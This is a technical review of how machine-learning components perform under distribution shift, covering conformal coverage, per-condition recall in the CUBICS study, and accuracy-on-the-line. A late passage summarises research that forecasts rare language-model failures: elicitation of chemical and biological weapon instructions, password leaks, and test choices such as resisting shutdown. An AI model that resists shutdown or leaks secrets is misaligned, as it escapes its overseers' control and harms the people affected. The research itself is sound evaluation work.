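The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with a skin classifier whose patients are 95 percent white and 5 percent black. Its prediction sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 92 percent of white patients but only 62 percent of black patients and still meet the 90 percent target.

They found a similar pattern in real images of seven skin conditions. Coverage met the target overall and exceeded it for the common mole, but was too low for the other six conditions, including melanoma. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports the same weakness in a test on everyday photographs, a tenth of which came from outside the original data set. The standard method's coverage averaged 90 percent but fell short on images where the classifier was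 unreliable, so people who trust every prediction set equally will be misled most often on those images.

Developers can calibrate separately for each group of inputs, but they need enough labelled examples of every group, including rare ones. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a team with that much data might do better to improve the classifier with it.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) shows that separate calibration can produce more false alarms than any car could act on. The paper uses conformal risk control, a related method that adjusts the detector's confidence threshold to limit the expected share of objects it misses, here to 20 percent. Unlike the ECE, this measure counts pedestrians without a box. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the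 misses back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

Their detector was trained on general photographs, not specifically on road scenes, so a purpose-built one might do better. Separate thresholds also work only if the system can tell which conditions it is in, and their camera-based weather estimates failed to distinguish fog.

### Calibration and coverage after a change of data

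*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison of many methods in which dataset shift worsened both accuracy and calibration. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across different domains, still finds that calibration often fails under shift. Models may become overconfident or underconfident, and the direction can differ between types of object. A calibration temperature chosen on daytime images may therefore be wrong for nighttime images.

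Several recent medical studies measured how far coverage falls. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) trained networks to sort retinal photographs into five grades of diabetic eye disease, then calibrated for 90 percent coverage on images from the same collection. With the simplest score, one network reached 90.5 percent coverage on other images from that collection, but only 65.7 percent on images from another clinic in India.

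For severe disease at the second clinic, coverage was 30.2 percent. This figure comes from only 84 images, but even the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval (21 to 40 percent) is far below the target. Severe cases made up about 5 percent of the training images and 18 percent of those at the second clinic. This prior shift occurred along with a change of camera, and it gave more weight to the grade on which the method did worst.

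Hasan and colleagues restricted the sets to neighbouring grades, which raised coverage of severe cases to 71 percent with the same network. This simple use of medical knowledge improved coverage greatly but left it well short of the target.

The ECE did not reveal these failures. In a repeat with a different kind of network, coverage fell from 92.0 percent on the original collection to 63.2 percent on a third data set, while the ECE improved slightly, from 0.150 to 0.137. This could happen if the network was underconfident on the original images, because a fall in accuracy would then bring it closer to the network's confidence.

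*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Models of chronic kidney disease had a coverage target of 90 percent but achieved only 22 to 25 percent on patients from a different database. Two of the models narrowed their predictions to a single answer for almost every patient, so their output looked decisive even though about three quarters of it was wrong. The study recommends conformal coverage as a clear signal that a model is outside its valid domain. But calculating coverage requires knowing the correct answers, which may not be available for months in a hospital and may never be available in a car.

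Correcting for shift by calculation alone may not be enough. One standard correction gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports coverage of 84.7 percent in a new group of patients both with and without this weighting, against a target of 95 percent. The method corrects for covariate shift, so it cannot be expected to help if the relationship between inputs and answers has also changed.

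### Recalibration with local data

Recalibrating on new labelled data from the place of use can restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three clinics and found that coverage fell below target at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics brought it back to the target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that, after recalibration on 1,000 images from an outside data set, coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2 percent, against a target of 90 percent. The theorem predicts this result because the new calibration images are exchangeable with the new inputs.

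Recalibration does not change the model, so its prediction sets may have to grow to reach the claimed coverage. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested several networks on retinal scans from other sites. At one site, a network's coverage was 75.4 percent without local data and 95.4 percent after calibration on a tenth of the local scans. The coverage claim then held, but the network was much less useful to a doctor, because the average set had grown from 1.04 to 1.91 diagnoses and the share of patients given a single diagnosis had fallen from 95 to 21 percent.

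A hospital can at least collect local data once and use it for some time. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that in driving, exchangeability may fail whenever the weather, lighting or sensors change. Fog, for example, may clear long before anyone has labelled 1,000 images of it.

### Predicting the error of a position estimate

Denney and Pai, who helped develop the hazard contribution modes, also worked on predicting the size of each error. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) studies an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline and on which side. A second model predicts how wrong that estimate is.

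The second model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats the errors on different images as jointly normally distributed and more strongly correlated the more similar the images are. The simplest case has one training image, with a known error e. For a new image whose error has correlation ρ with it, the prediction is:

Expected error = ρe, with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ²)

Here s is the standard deviation before the model has seen any data. Suppose e is 0.40 metres and s is 0.50 metres. For a very similar image, with a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts an error of 0.36 metres with a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. For a very different image, with a correlation of 0.1, it predicts an error of 0.04 metres with a standard deviation of 0.50 metres. The second prediction is close to zero only because the training image barely affects it, as the large standard deviation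 shows.

Engineers can turn such a prediction into the probability that an output meets its requirement. If the expected error is 0.1 metres, the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, and the requirement allows 0.5 metres either way, the probability is about 98 percent. Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement for their example and reported only the predicted distributions.

They collected their data in a flight simulator at one airport. The network learned from images taken at noon in clear weather. They then ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons, and used 600 of these, with their known errors, to train the Gaussian process. There were three test sets:

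- Set1 had other images from clear and overcast noons.
- Set2 had images from foggy noons.
- Set3 had images from clear evenings at 6 p.m.

On Set1, 68 percent of the actual errors were within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91 percent were within two. For a normal distribution, the figures would be about 68 and 95 percent. Asaadi and colleagues call the model reasonably accurate in its training environment. But 9 percent of the errors were more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with an expected 5 percent or so, and errors that far from the prediction matter most for safety.

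The Gaussian process's predictions were noticeably less certain on Set2 and Set3, and Asaadi and colleagues conclude that neither model could be trusted in these unseen environments. They give the share of errors within one and two standard deviations only for Set1, so they base this conclusion on the rise in uncertainty, not on measured errors in fog or evening light. They suggest using such a rise to detect dataset shift during operation.

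The uncertainty also rose in familiar conditions. In one sequence of about 1,200 images from a clear noon, it was unusually high for the first 350, and some actual errors were more than two standard deviations from the prediction. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that their 600 training images did not cover this part of the environment well enough. A label such as "clear noon" was therefore too broad to show where the error predictions were reliable.

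The Gaussian process has another weakness, which they acknowledge. It compares images only through the features that the position network extracts from them. If the network extracts similar features from a clean centreline and a strip of fresh tar, the Gaussian process will treat the two images as alike and may predict a small error with unjustified certainty.

Measuring the conditions separately would avoid this dependence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes this for a self-parking car. Hazard analysis and fault trees are used to identify conditions that affect the car's obstacle detector, such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. A Bayesian network links these conditions to the detector's performance through probabilities, and uses current measurements to calculate an "expected performance" and its variance.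 The term here means an average forecast for the present conditions, so a low value in thick fog would still be expected performance even if it were far below the car's requirements.

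## What average performance hides within the tested conditions

Engineers can forecast a detector's performance in thick fog only if they have recorded how it performed in fog. A single figure for the whole test set combines the results on foggy images with the results on all the others, so it can mislead an analyst even when the detector meets only conditions that its developers tested.

### Overall performance as a weighted sum

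Suppose engineers assign every pedestrian in a test to one situation, such as clear daylight or fog at dawn. The detector's overall recall, the share of pedestrians it finds, is then:

R = Σ w_i · r_i

Here r_i is the recall in situation i, and w_i is the share of all pedestrians who appear in that situation. This share can differ from the situation's share of driving time. If fog keeps people indoors, a tenth of driving time may be in fog but include only a twentieth of the pedestrians. Dong and colleagues sum over small cells of the input space in the same way, but an engineer can name the situations used here.

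A situation with a small weight barely affects R, however badly the detector performs in it. A strength in one situation can also offset a weakness in another. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained the same type of detector on two sets of 30,000 images from driving videos recorded in the United States. One set contained only daytime images and the other a random mixture. The two detectors had almost equal average precision overall, at 28.1 and 28.3, but on images taken outside daytime the first scored 23.6 and the second 26.0. A team that compared only the overall scores would have had little reason to prefer the second detector for a car that drives at night.

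### The CUBICS study

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate performance record for each situation. They trained a YOLOv12-Large detector on BDD100K and ran it on validation images, which they sorted by weather and time of day. They recorded whether the detector found each labelled person.

| Situation | Persons | Found | Recall | CUBICS estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
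| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall is close to the recall in clear daylight but very far from the recall in fog. Only 22 people, fewer than one in a thousand, appear in fog at dawn or dusk, so if the detector had found all of them, the pooled recall would have risen only from 65.3 to 65.4 percent.

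Twenty-two people are also too few to measure recall in fog precisely. The exact 95 percent binomial interval for 5 of 22 runs from 8 to 45 percent. The upper end is well below 65 percent, so chance would be a poor explanation for the gap if the observations were independent.

The 22 persons are probably not independent observations, because people in the same image share the same fog, light and camera. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) leaves fog out of its tests on BDD100K because the validation set has only 13 foggy images, counting all times of day. If the 22 persons came in pairs that the detector always found or missed together, they would count as about 11 observations. The interval for 3 of 11 runs from 6 to 61 percent, and its upper end nearly reaches the recall in clear daylight. If all 22 were in one image, they would provide very little evidence about fog in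 general.

It is also unclear which images Herd and colleagues counted. They refer to the standard validation set of 10,000 images, but *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) lists only 13,262 pedestrians in that set, a little over half of Herd and colleagues' 24,650. If the other pedestrians came from images the detector had trained on, the recall figures would be too favourable.

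Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS for field data, such as results from a component that processes real inputs without controlling the car. The figures above come from labelled images, and their weights reflect how people assembled the collection. Yu and colleagues report about as many night videos as day videos, but a delivery van might drive almost entirely by day. Calculating the overall recall for that van requires replacing the weights with ones that match its driving conditions.

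### How CUBICS updates its estimates

CUBICS uses subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that represents a claim by amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. If the detector has found r persons in a situation and missed s, then:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimate = belief + a · uncertainty

The base rate a is the recall that engineers would assume without any data. With a = 0.5, the formulas give the same estimate as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. For fog, the estimate is 6/24, or 0.25, instead of 5/22.

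Sometimes the system is unsure which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to clear weather and 0.2 to fog, and the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for clear weather and 0.2 to the record for fog. This split ignores the evidence that the miss itself provides about the weather. If the detector misses 35 percent of people in clear weather and 77 percent in fog, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of fog after a miss from 0.2 to about 0.35. Without this correction, CUBICS makes its estimates for the two situations more alike than they should be.

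Herd and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, each with a known failure rate. After 5,000 cycles the estimates had settled close to the true rates, with more uncertainty for rare situations. But neither the simulation nor the experiment with BDD100K tested the splitting of evidence, because the simulation always provided the true situation and each BDD100K image already had a weather label.

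### Sensitivity to assumptions, labels and scarce data

Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for clear daylight from 0.6499 to 0.6503. The estimate for fog rose by nearly 7 percentage points, from 0.217 to 0.283. Herd and colleagues describe this shift as roughly 3 percent, which is the change from the neutral base rate to either extreme. Two teams with the same 22 observations could report noticeably different figures if they chose different base rates.

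They also moved up to half of the evidence from clear daylight into the records for snowy nights and for fog at dawn, to simulate mislabelled weather. Both estimates rose, and the one for fog was more sensitive because it had little evidence of its own. By their formulas, the estimate for fog would double from 0.25 to 0.51 if only 1 percent of the clear-daylight evidence, about 42 persons, went into the fog record by mistake.

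Herd and colleagues conclude that such mistakes mainly make the situations look alike and do not lead to overconfidence. They say that uncertainty increases as more evidence is misplaced, but under their formula uncertainty must fall in the record that receives the misplaced evidence, here from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate for fog would be both too high and too confident. This could easily happen where software assigns the labels, since the network that Yu and colleagues trained to recognise weather and scene type was right only 50 to 60 percent of the time on average.

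The last test had a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Plain counting gives a recall of zero, whereas CUBICS gives an estimate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. The CUBICS result is more sensible, but conventional statistics can express the same doubt. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 0 detections out of 1 runs from 0 to 97.5 percent.

### The uncertainty of the overall figure

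When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, weighting each by its share of the data, they got 0.6532 again. The two figures have to agree closely because, with those weights, the sum is the number of persons found divided by the total number of persons. But the uncertainty was 21 times as large. By their formula, the recombined estimate is only as precise as one from about 1,150 observations, and an approximate 95 percent interval widens from ±0.6 to ±2.8 percentage points.

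Herd and colleagues attribute the increase to scarce data in some situations and to doubt about how often each situation occurs. But the pooled figure already includes both, as this identity shows:

R(1 − R) = Σ w_i · r_i(1 − r_i) + Σ w_i · (r_i − R)²

Dividing the left side by the number of persons gives the sampling variance of the pooled recall. The first sum on the right comes from the finite counts within situations and the second from estimating the weights. If the test persons are a random sample of those the car will meet, this variance already includes both sources of uncertainty, so the extra width seems to come from the rules of subjective logic. A wider interval may still be prudent because the weights in service could differ from those in the data, but estimating the size of that difference requires information about where the car will drive.

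### More fog with the same detector

Suppose a car meets pedestrians only in clear weather, where the detector finds 65 percent of them, and in fog, where it finds 23 percent. In the tests, 2 percent of the pedestrians were in fog:

R = 0.98 · 0.65 + 0.02 · 0.23 = 0.642

The car then spends an autumn on a foggy coast, where 20 percent of the pedestrians are in fog:

R = 0.80 · 0.65 + 0.20 · 0.23 = 0.566

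The detector now misses 4,340 of every 10,000 pedestrians instead of 3,584, although neither the detector nor its recall in either kind of weather has changed. An analyst with only the pooled baseline would see recall fall by almost 8 percentage points and might look for a damaged camera. With a separate baseline for each kind of weather, the analyst could apply the new weather proportions and find that the expected recall is 0.566, the same as the observed figure.

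The opposite mistake, missing a real decline, is more dangerous. Suppose fog on the coast drops back to 2 percent while a dirty lens reduces recall in clear weather from 65 to 57 percent, which raises misses there by nearly a quarter. Overall recall is then 56.3 percent, almost the same as in the foggy autumn, because the better weather offsets the decline.

Analysts can separate the two effects by splitting the change in overall recall:

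ΔR = Σ (w_i′ − w_i) · r_i + Σ w_i′ · (r_i′ − r_i)

The primes mark the later values. The first sum is the effect of the change in the mix of situations, and the second is the effect of the change in performance within them. The second sum is zero for the foggy autumn. For the dirty lens, the improved mix adds 7.6 percentage points and the worse performance subtracts 7.8.

### What counts as expected

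Whether a miss is expected in Smith and colleagues' sense depends on how finely engineers have divided the baseline, as the example of people in dark clothing showed. In the CUBICS data, a miss in fog is unexpected against the pooled recall of 65 percent but expected against the 23 percent recall in fog.

The difference between the pooled and fog baselines is clearer over a series of cases. If misses were independent, a detector with the pooled recall of 0.653 would have only about one chance in 18,000 of finding 5 or fewer of 22 people. An analyst using the pooled baseline would therefore call such a result unexpected, even though it matches the detector's record in fog.

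Engineers who have the fog baseline know that they must restrict the car's use in fog, improve the detector or add another sensor, even if the detector matches it. With the pooled baseline, they might wait for misses in service before doing any of these.

A team could also abuse its freedom to divide the tested conditions into categories. After an accident, it could define a narrow category, such as people in grey coats in fog at dawn, that contains little besides similar failures, and then describe the failure as expected. Analysts can prevent this by defining the categories before they examine the results. If they add a category later, they should collect new test data for it before anyone uses it as a reference.

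### The cost of finer division

Dividing the test data further leaves fewer observations in each cell. Engineers need about 350 independent observations to measure a recall near 0.65 to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The 24,650 people in the CUBICS study would be enough for about 70 equally filled cells.

BDD100K has labels for six kinds of weather, six types of scene and three times of day, which make 108 combinations. If the persons were divided evenly, each combination would have about 228. Adding five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the road is wet, would produce 3,456 combinations with about seven persons in each. Real data are much less even, and only 22 of these persons are in fog. Testing for rare failures takes even more data. If the runway sign detector had to meet its limit separately in ten kinds of weather, it would need ten tests, each with 14,978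 approaches and no misses.

Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical or factored models for this problem. Such a model might estimate recall in fog at dawn partly from results in fog at other times and in clear weather at dawn. It needs less data because it assumes the situations have something in common. If low light and fog together are much worse than either alone, the estimate will be too high.

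Engineers can also choose divisions that affect the detector more. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, applied 17 artificial degradations, including types of noise and blur, to labelled photographs and measured how a fixed person detector responded. The detector's response to a given degradation differed by an average of 0.009 between separate sets of images, compared with 0.13 between different degradations. This supports keeping separate baselines where there is enough data.

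They also found that degradations from different families could affect the detector similarly. Whether two degradations belonged to the same family predicted whether their effects were similar little better than chance. Their images were artificial, so real weather may have different effects. Still, a team that treats blur and noise as separate categories might be using up data on a distinction that matters little to its detector, while overlooking how severe the blur is.

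The division of test results should also reflect how dangerous each miss would be. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* reports that more than half of the labelled objects in BDD100K are small in the image, and Yu and colleagues report that about half are partly hidden. An overall recall of 65 percent therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses a third of the people directly in front of the car. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more serious than missing a distant one behind an obstacle, but they count the two misses equally. For braking, dividing the results by distance may be more important than dividing them by weather.

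### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some errors are so rare that a practical test may not contain one, however engineers divide the results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such errors from inputs that almost cause them. They study language models, which generate text and can give different answers to the same query.

For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model produces an unwanted output, even if it has not yet done so. They convert p to a score:

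ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is close to a straight line at the upper end:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

S(ψ) is that share. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to find the score that only one query in n should exceed. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the extreme-value distribution it is based on.

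Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of queries each have at least a one in 10⁶ chance of producing the output, and the riskiest 0.1 percent each have at least a one in 10⁵ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, and on the straight line it falls by the same factor, 5/6, each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 1 in 15,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 3,000.

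In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had another model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, to try to obtain instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets, and usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. They compared their method with one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

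| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. It is better for a forecast to be too high than too low, since a low forecast gives false reassurance.

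A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key word from the instructions, which is closer to real misuse. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, and 75 percent of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half. In another set of tests, a model chose between two actions, one of which was harmful, such as resisting being switched off. Forecasts of how many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead to the harmful choice had an average error of 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal method.

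Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate their method as well as the data. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution, but real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

The same reasoning could apply to a learned component if engineers have a graded measure of how badly it does on each input. Suppose a distance estimator's error exceeds 0.20 metres in one image in 100 and 0.30 metres in one in 1,000. If the share keeps falling tenfold with every additional 0.10 metres, the error should exceed 0.60 metres in one image in a million. Engineers would then expect an error of 0.5 metres over a long period of service, even if no test had produced one. They would expect an error of 2 metres in only one image in 10²⁰, so seeing one would be strong evidence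 that something had changed or that the extrapolation was wrong.

### Rare kinds of input and predictable failures

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains when such a line gives a wrong forecast by dividing the forecast error into several parts. One part depends on how many top scores the analyst uses and how far the forecast extends, and for most practical choices it makes the forecast too high. Another depends on whether the true curve bends, and it lowers the forecast if extreme failures become rare more slowly than the line implies.

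The greatest danger arises when a rare kind of input with a high risk of failure is missing from the test but appears in service. In one experiment, a program had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 1.5 grids in 1,000 were full of traps, and the rest had none. A test of 100 grids would contain no trapped grid about 86 percent of the time, while a test of 2,000 would contain at least one about 95 percent of the time. Even a line that fits the ordinary grids perfectly is no use for predicting performance on the trapped ones.

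Fog at dawn or dusk is rarer still in the CUBICS data. A random sample of 500 persons has about a 64 percent chance of including nobody in those conditions. A team that extrapolated from such a sample would be predicting how the detector fails in other conditions.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a pool of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that represents service. Each time, they fit the line to the test set and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between the line and the worst results in the larger set. They block adjustments that would make the forecast more accurate by increasing the risk on an input.

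This restriction is necessary because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an illustrative run without the restriction, a language model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast chance of it revealing the password on the worst prompt was 35 percent, and the actual chance was 93 percent. After training, the forecast was 97.8 percent and the actual chance was 98.3 percent.

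With the restriction, the squared forecast error for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly eight. Ordinary training to reduce leaks reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 20. Both methods made the worst leak extremely unlikely, but ordinary training changed the model's other responses far more. In the grid experiment, the new method alone improved the forecast by a factor of 14, and ordinary training improved it by a factor of 15. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

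These experiments were small, with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters and an eight-by-eight grid. The researchers built the rare inputs themselves, so they knew what was rare and could put enough of it into the training pools. A team that knows its detector will encounter fog can likewise collect foggy images, measure recall on them separately and weight the result appropriately. But extrapolating from the images it already has will not reveal a kind of input that nobody thought to collect.

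## How far test results carry over when operating conditions change

Images of fog provide a useful baseline only if they resemble the fog the car will meet. This resemblance is hard to achieve even when engineers try to repeat conditions exactly, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found when they rebuilt a well-known test set (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

### A second test set from the same source

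ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories such as animals and household objects. For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on one fixed set of its photographs. Recht and colleagues assembled a new set by following the original procedure. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period. They then paid online workers to select the images that showed a given category from grids of 48, using instructions based on the original ones. From the results, they chose 10,000 correctly labelled images and ran existing classifiers on them.

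The classifiers' accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152, a widely used network, dropped from 78.3 to 67.0 percent. Sampling error cannot explain this, because a 95 percent confidence interval for 10,000 images extends at most about one point either way.

Another possible explanation was that developers had tuned their models to the old test images for years, which would have inflated the old scores. In that case, later models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. But more accurate models generally lost slightly less, as this fitted line shows (in percent):

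new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each additional point on the old set therefore corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the figure was 1.69 points. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably harder, though they acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every old score by about the same amount.

They then built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its category.

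| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images changed accuracy by about 14 points, although all three versions had the same source and correct labels. The original set had an average frequency of 0.71, so the first version should have been about as difficult. But each frequency is an estimate, perhaps from only ten workers, so some images may have reached the required frequency by luck and been harder than expected.

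A requirement to classify "Flickr photographs of these categories" would cover all three versions. An operational design domain can be just as imprecise about difficulty. If the developers of a runway sign detector discard images in which their labellers can barely see the sign, the miss rate they measure will be lower than the miss rate in service, even if the airports, weather and camera are the same. Analysts therefore need to know which images the developers discarded and why.

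### Accuracy before and after a change

The models kept almost the same ranking on the new ImageNet set. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how common this pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on changed data.

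The models often lay close to a straight line when their accuracies before and after the change were plotted on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1). The line explained 99.6 percent of the variation between the old and new ImageNet sets, 99.0 percent when the change was artificial fog, and 98.4 percent for models that had learned from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and then classified images from 2016 to 2018. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

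Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier has a skill s. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Suppose σ is 1 and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy of a classifier with skill 1.5 falls from 86 to 76 percent, and that of one with skill 2.5 falls from 96 to 92 percent. The better classifier stays ahead because the same images are hard for both. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

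This pattern helps engineers choose between models, since the one that does better in testing will usually do better after the change too. But they can't predict how accurate that model will be from the pattern alone, because the slope and position of the line depend on the change. To find them, engineers have to run several models on labelled data from the new conditions, and they could use the same data to measure their own component directly.

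Sometimes even the ranking of models by test accuracy is unreliable under new conditions. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in small images of breast cancer tissue. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on the familiar data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and imaged the tissue. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread significantly but did not remove it.

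### Shortcuts and pooled results

Models that rely on different cues can change rank when operating conditions change. A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a cue that accompanies the correct answer in the development data but may not do so in service, such as the background snow in the earlier example of bears and dogs.

The best models in testing often remain the best after conditions change, which is surprising if shortcuts are common. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, published in August 2025, attributes this to the data sets that researchers use to represent changed conditions, many of which leave out the changes that would make a shortcut harmful. For example, if the bears in both data sets are standing in snow, a model that relies on the snow to recognize them will score well on both.

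Another reason, according to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, is that pooled results can hide the failures. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ran them on data from another. They then used their method, OODSelect, to search the second data set for examples on which the best models from the first setting did badly. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they separated these from examples that were simply hard to classify.

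MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes tests of models on chest X-rays from different hospitals. Some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at the second, although their average performance there was high.

An invented example shows how this can happen. At the second hospital, model A is right for 80 percent of patients in a large group and 98 percent in a small one. Model B is right for 84 percent and 80 percent. If the large group contains three quarters of the patients, A has the higher overall accuracy, at 84.5 percent compared with 83 percent, even though B is better for most patients.

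The 75 percent figure calls for some caution, because a search for examples on which good models fail will find some by chance in any large data set. The result would be most convincing if models not used in the search also performed poorly on the same patients.

Wrong labels can also change how models rank. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy before and after a change negatively correlated. A likely reason is that a model learns to reproduce a wrong label from some irrelevant detail of the image, which may do little harm on familiar data but cause errors when such details change.

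The problem also occurs with audio. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn a type of sound from one or five examples. Their accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the type of sound, and fell further when the noise more often matched the examples of a different type. The further drop suggests that the classifiers were using the background as evidence, because unfamiliar noise alone would not favour a particular wrong answer.

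Shortcuts also make it harder to predict performance after a change. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for making such predictions without labelled data from the new conditions. The methods failed on data sets whose groups involved strong shortcuts. On groups without them, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was between 0.64 and 0.79. A method that forecasts well for harmless changes might therefore mislead a team about a change that turns a shortcut into a source of errors.

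Developers who try to remove a shortcut need enough suitable data to check whether they have succeeded. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), corrected models scored significantly higher on validation data than on test data. For one set of face photographs, the validation data favoured one version of the correction, but another version did better on the test data. Some groups had so few validation images that a model could classify them correctly by luck, since guessing between two possible answers gets two images right a quarter of the time.

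### Equal in testing, different in use

Shortcuts can affect two models differently even if the same team trained them on the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Nothing in such a process favors the one that will work best under other conditions.

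In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then tested the copies on ordinary images and on strongly altered versions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
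| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

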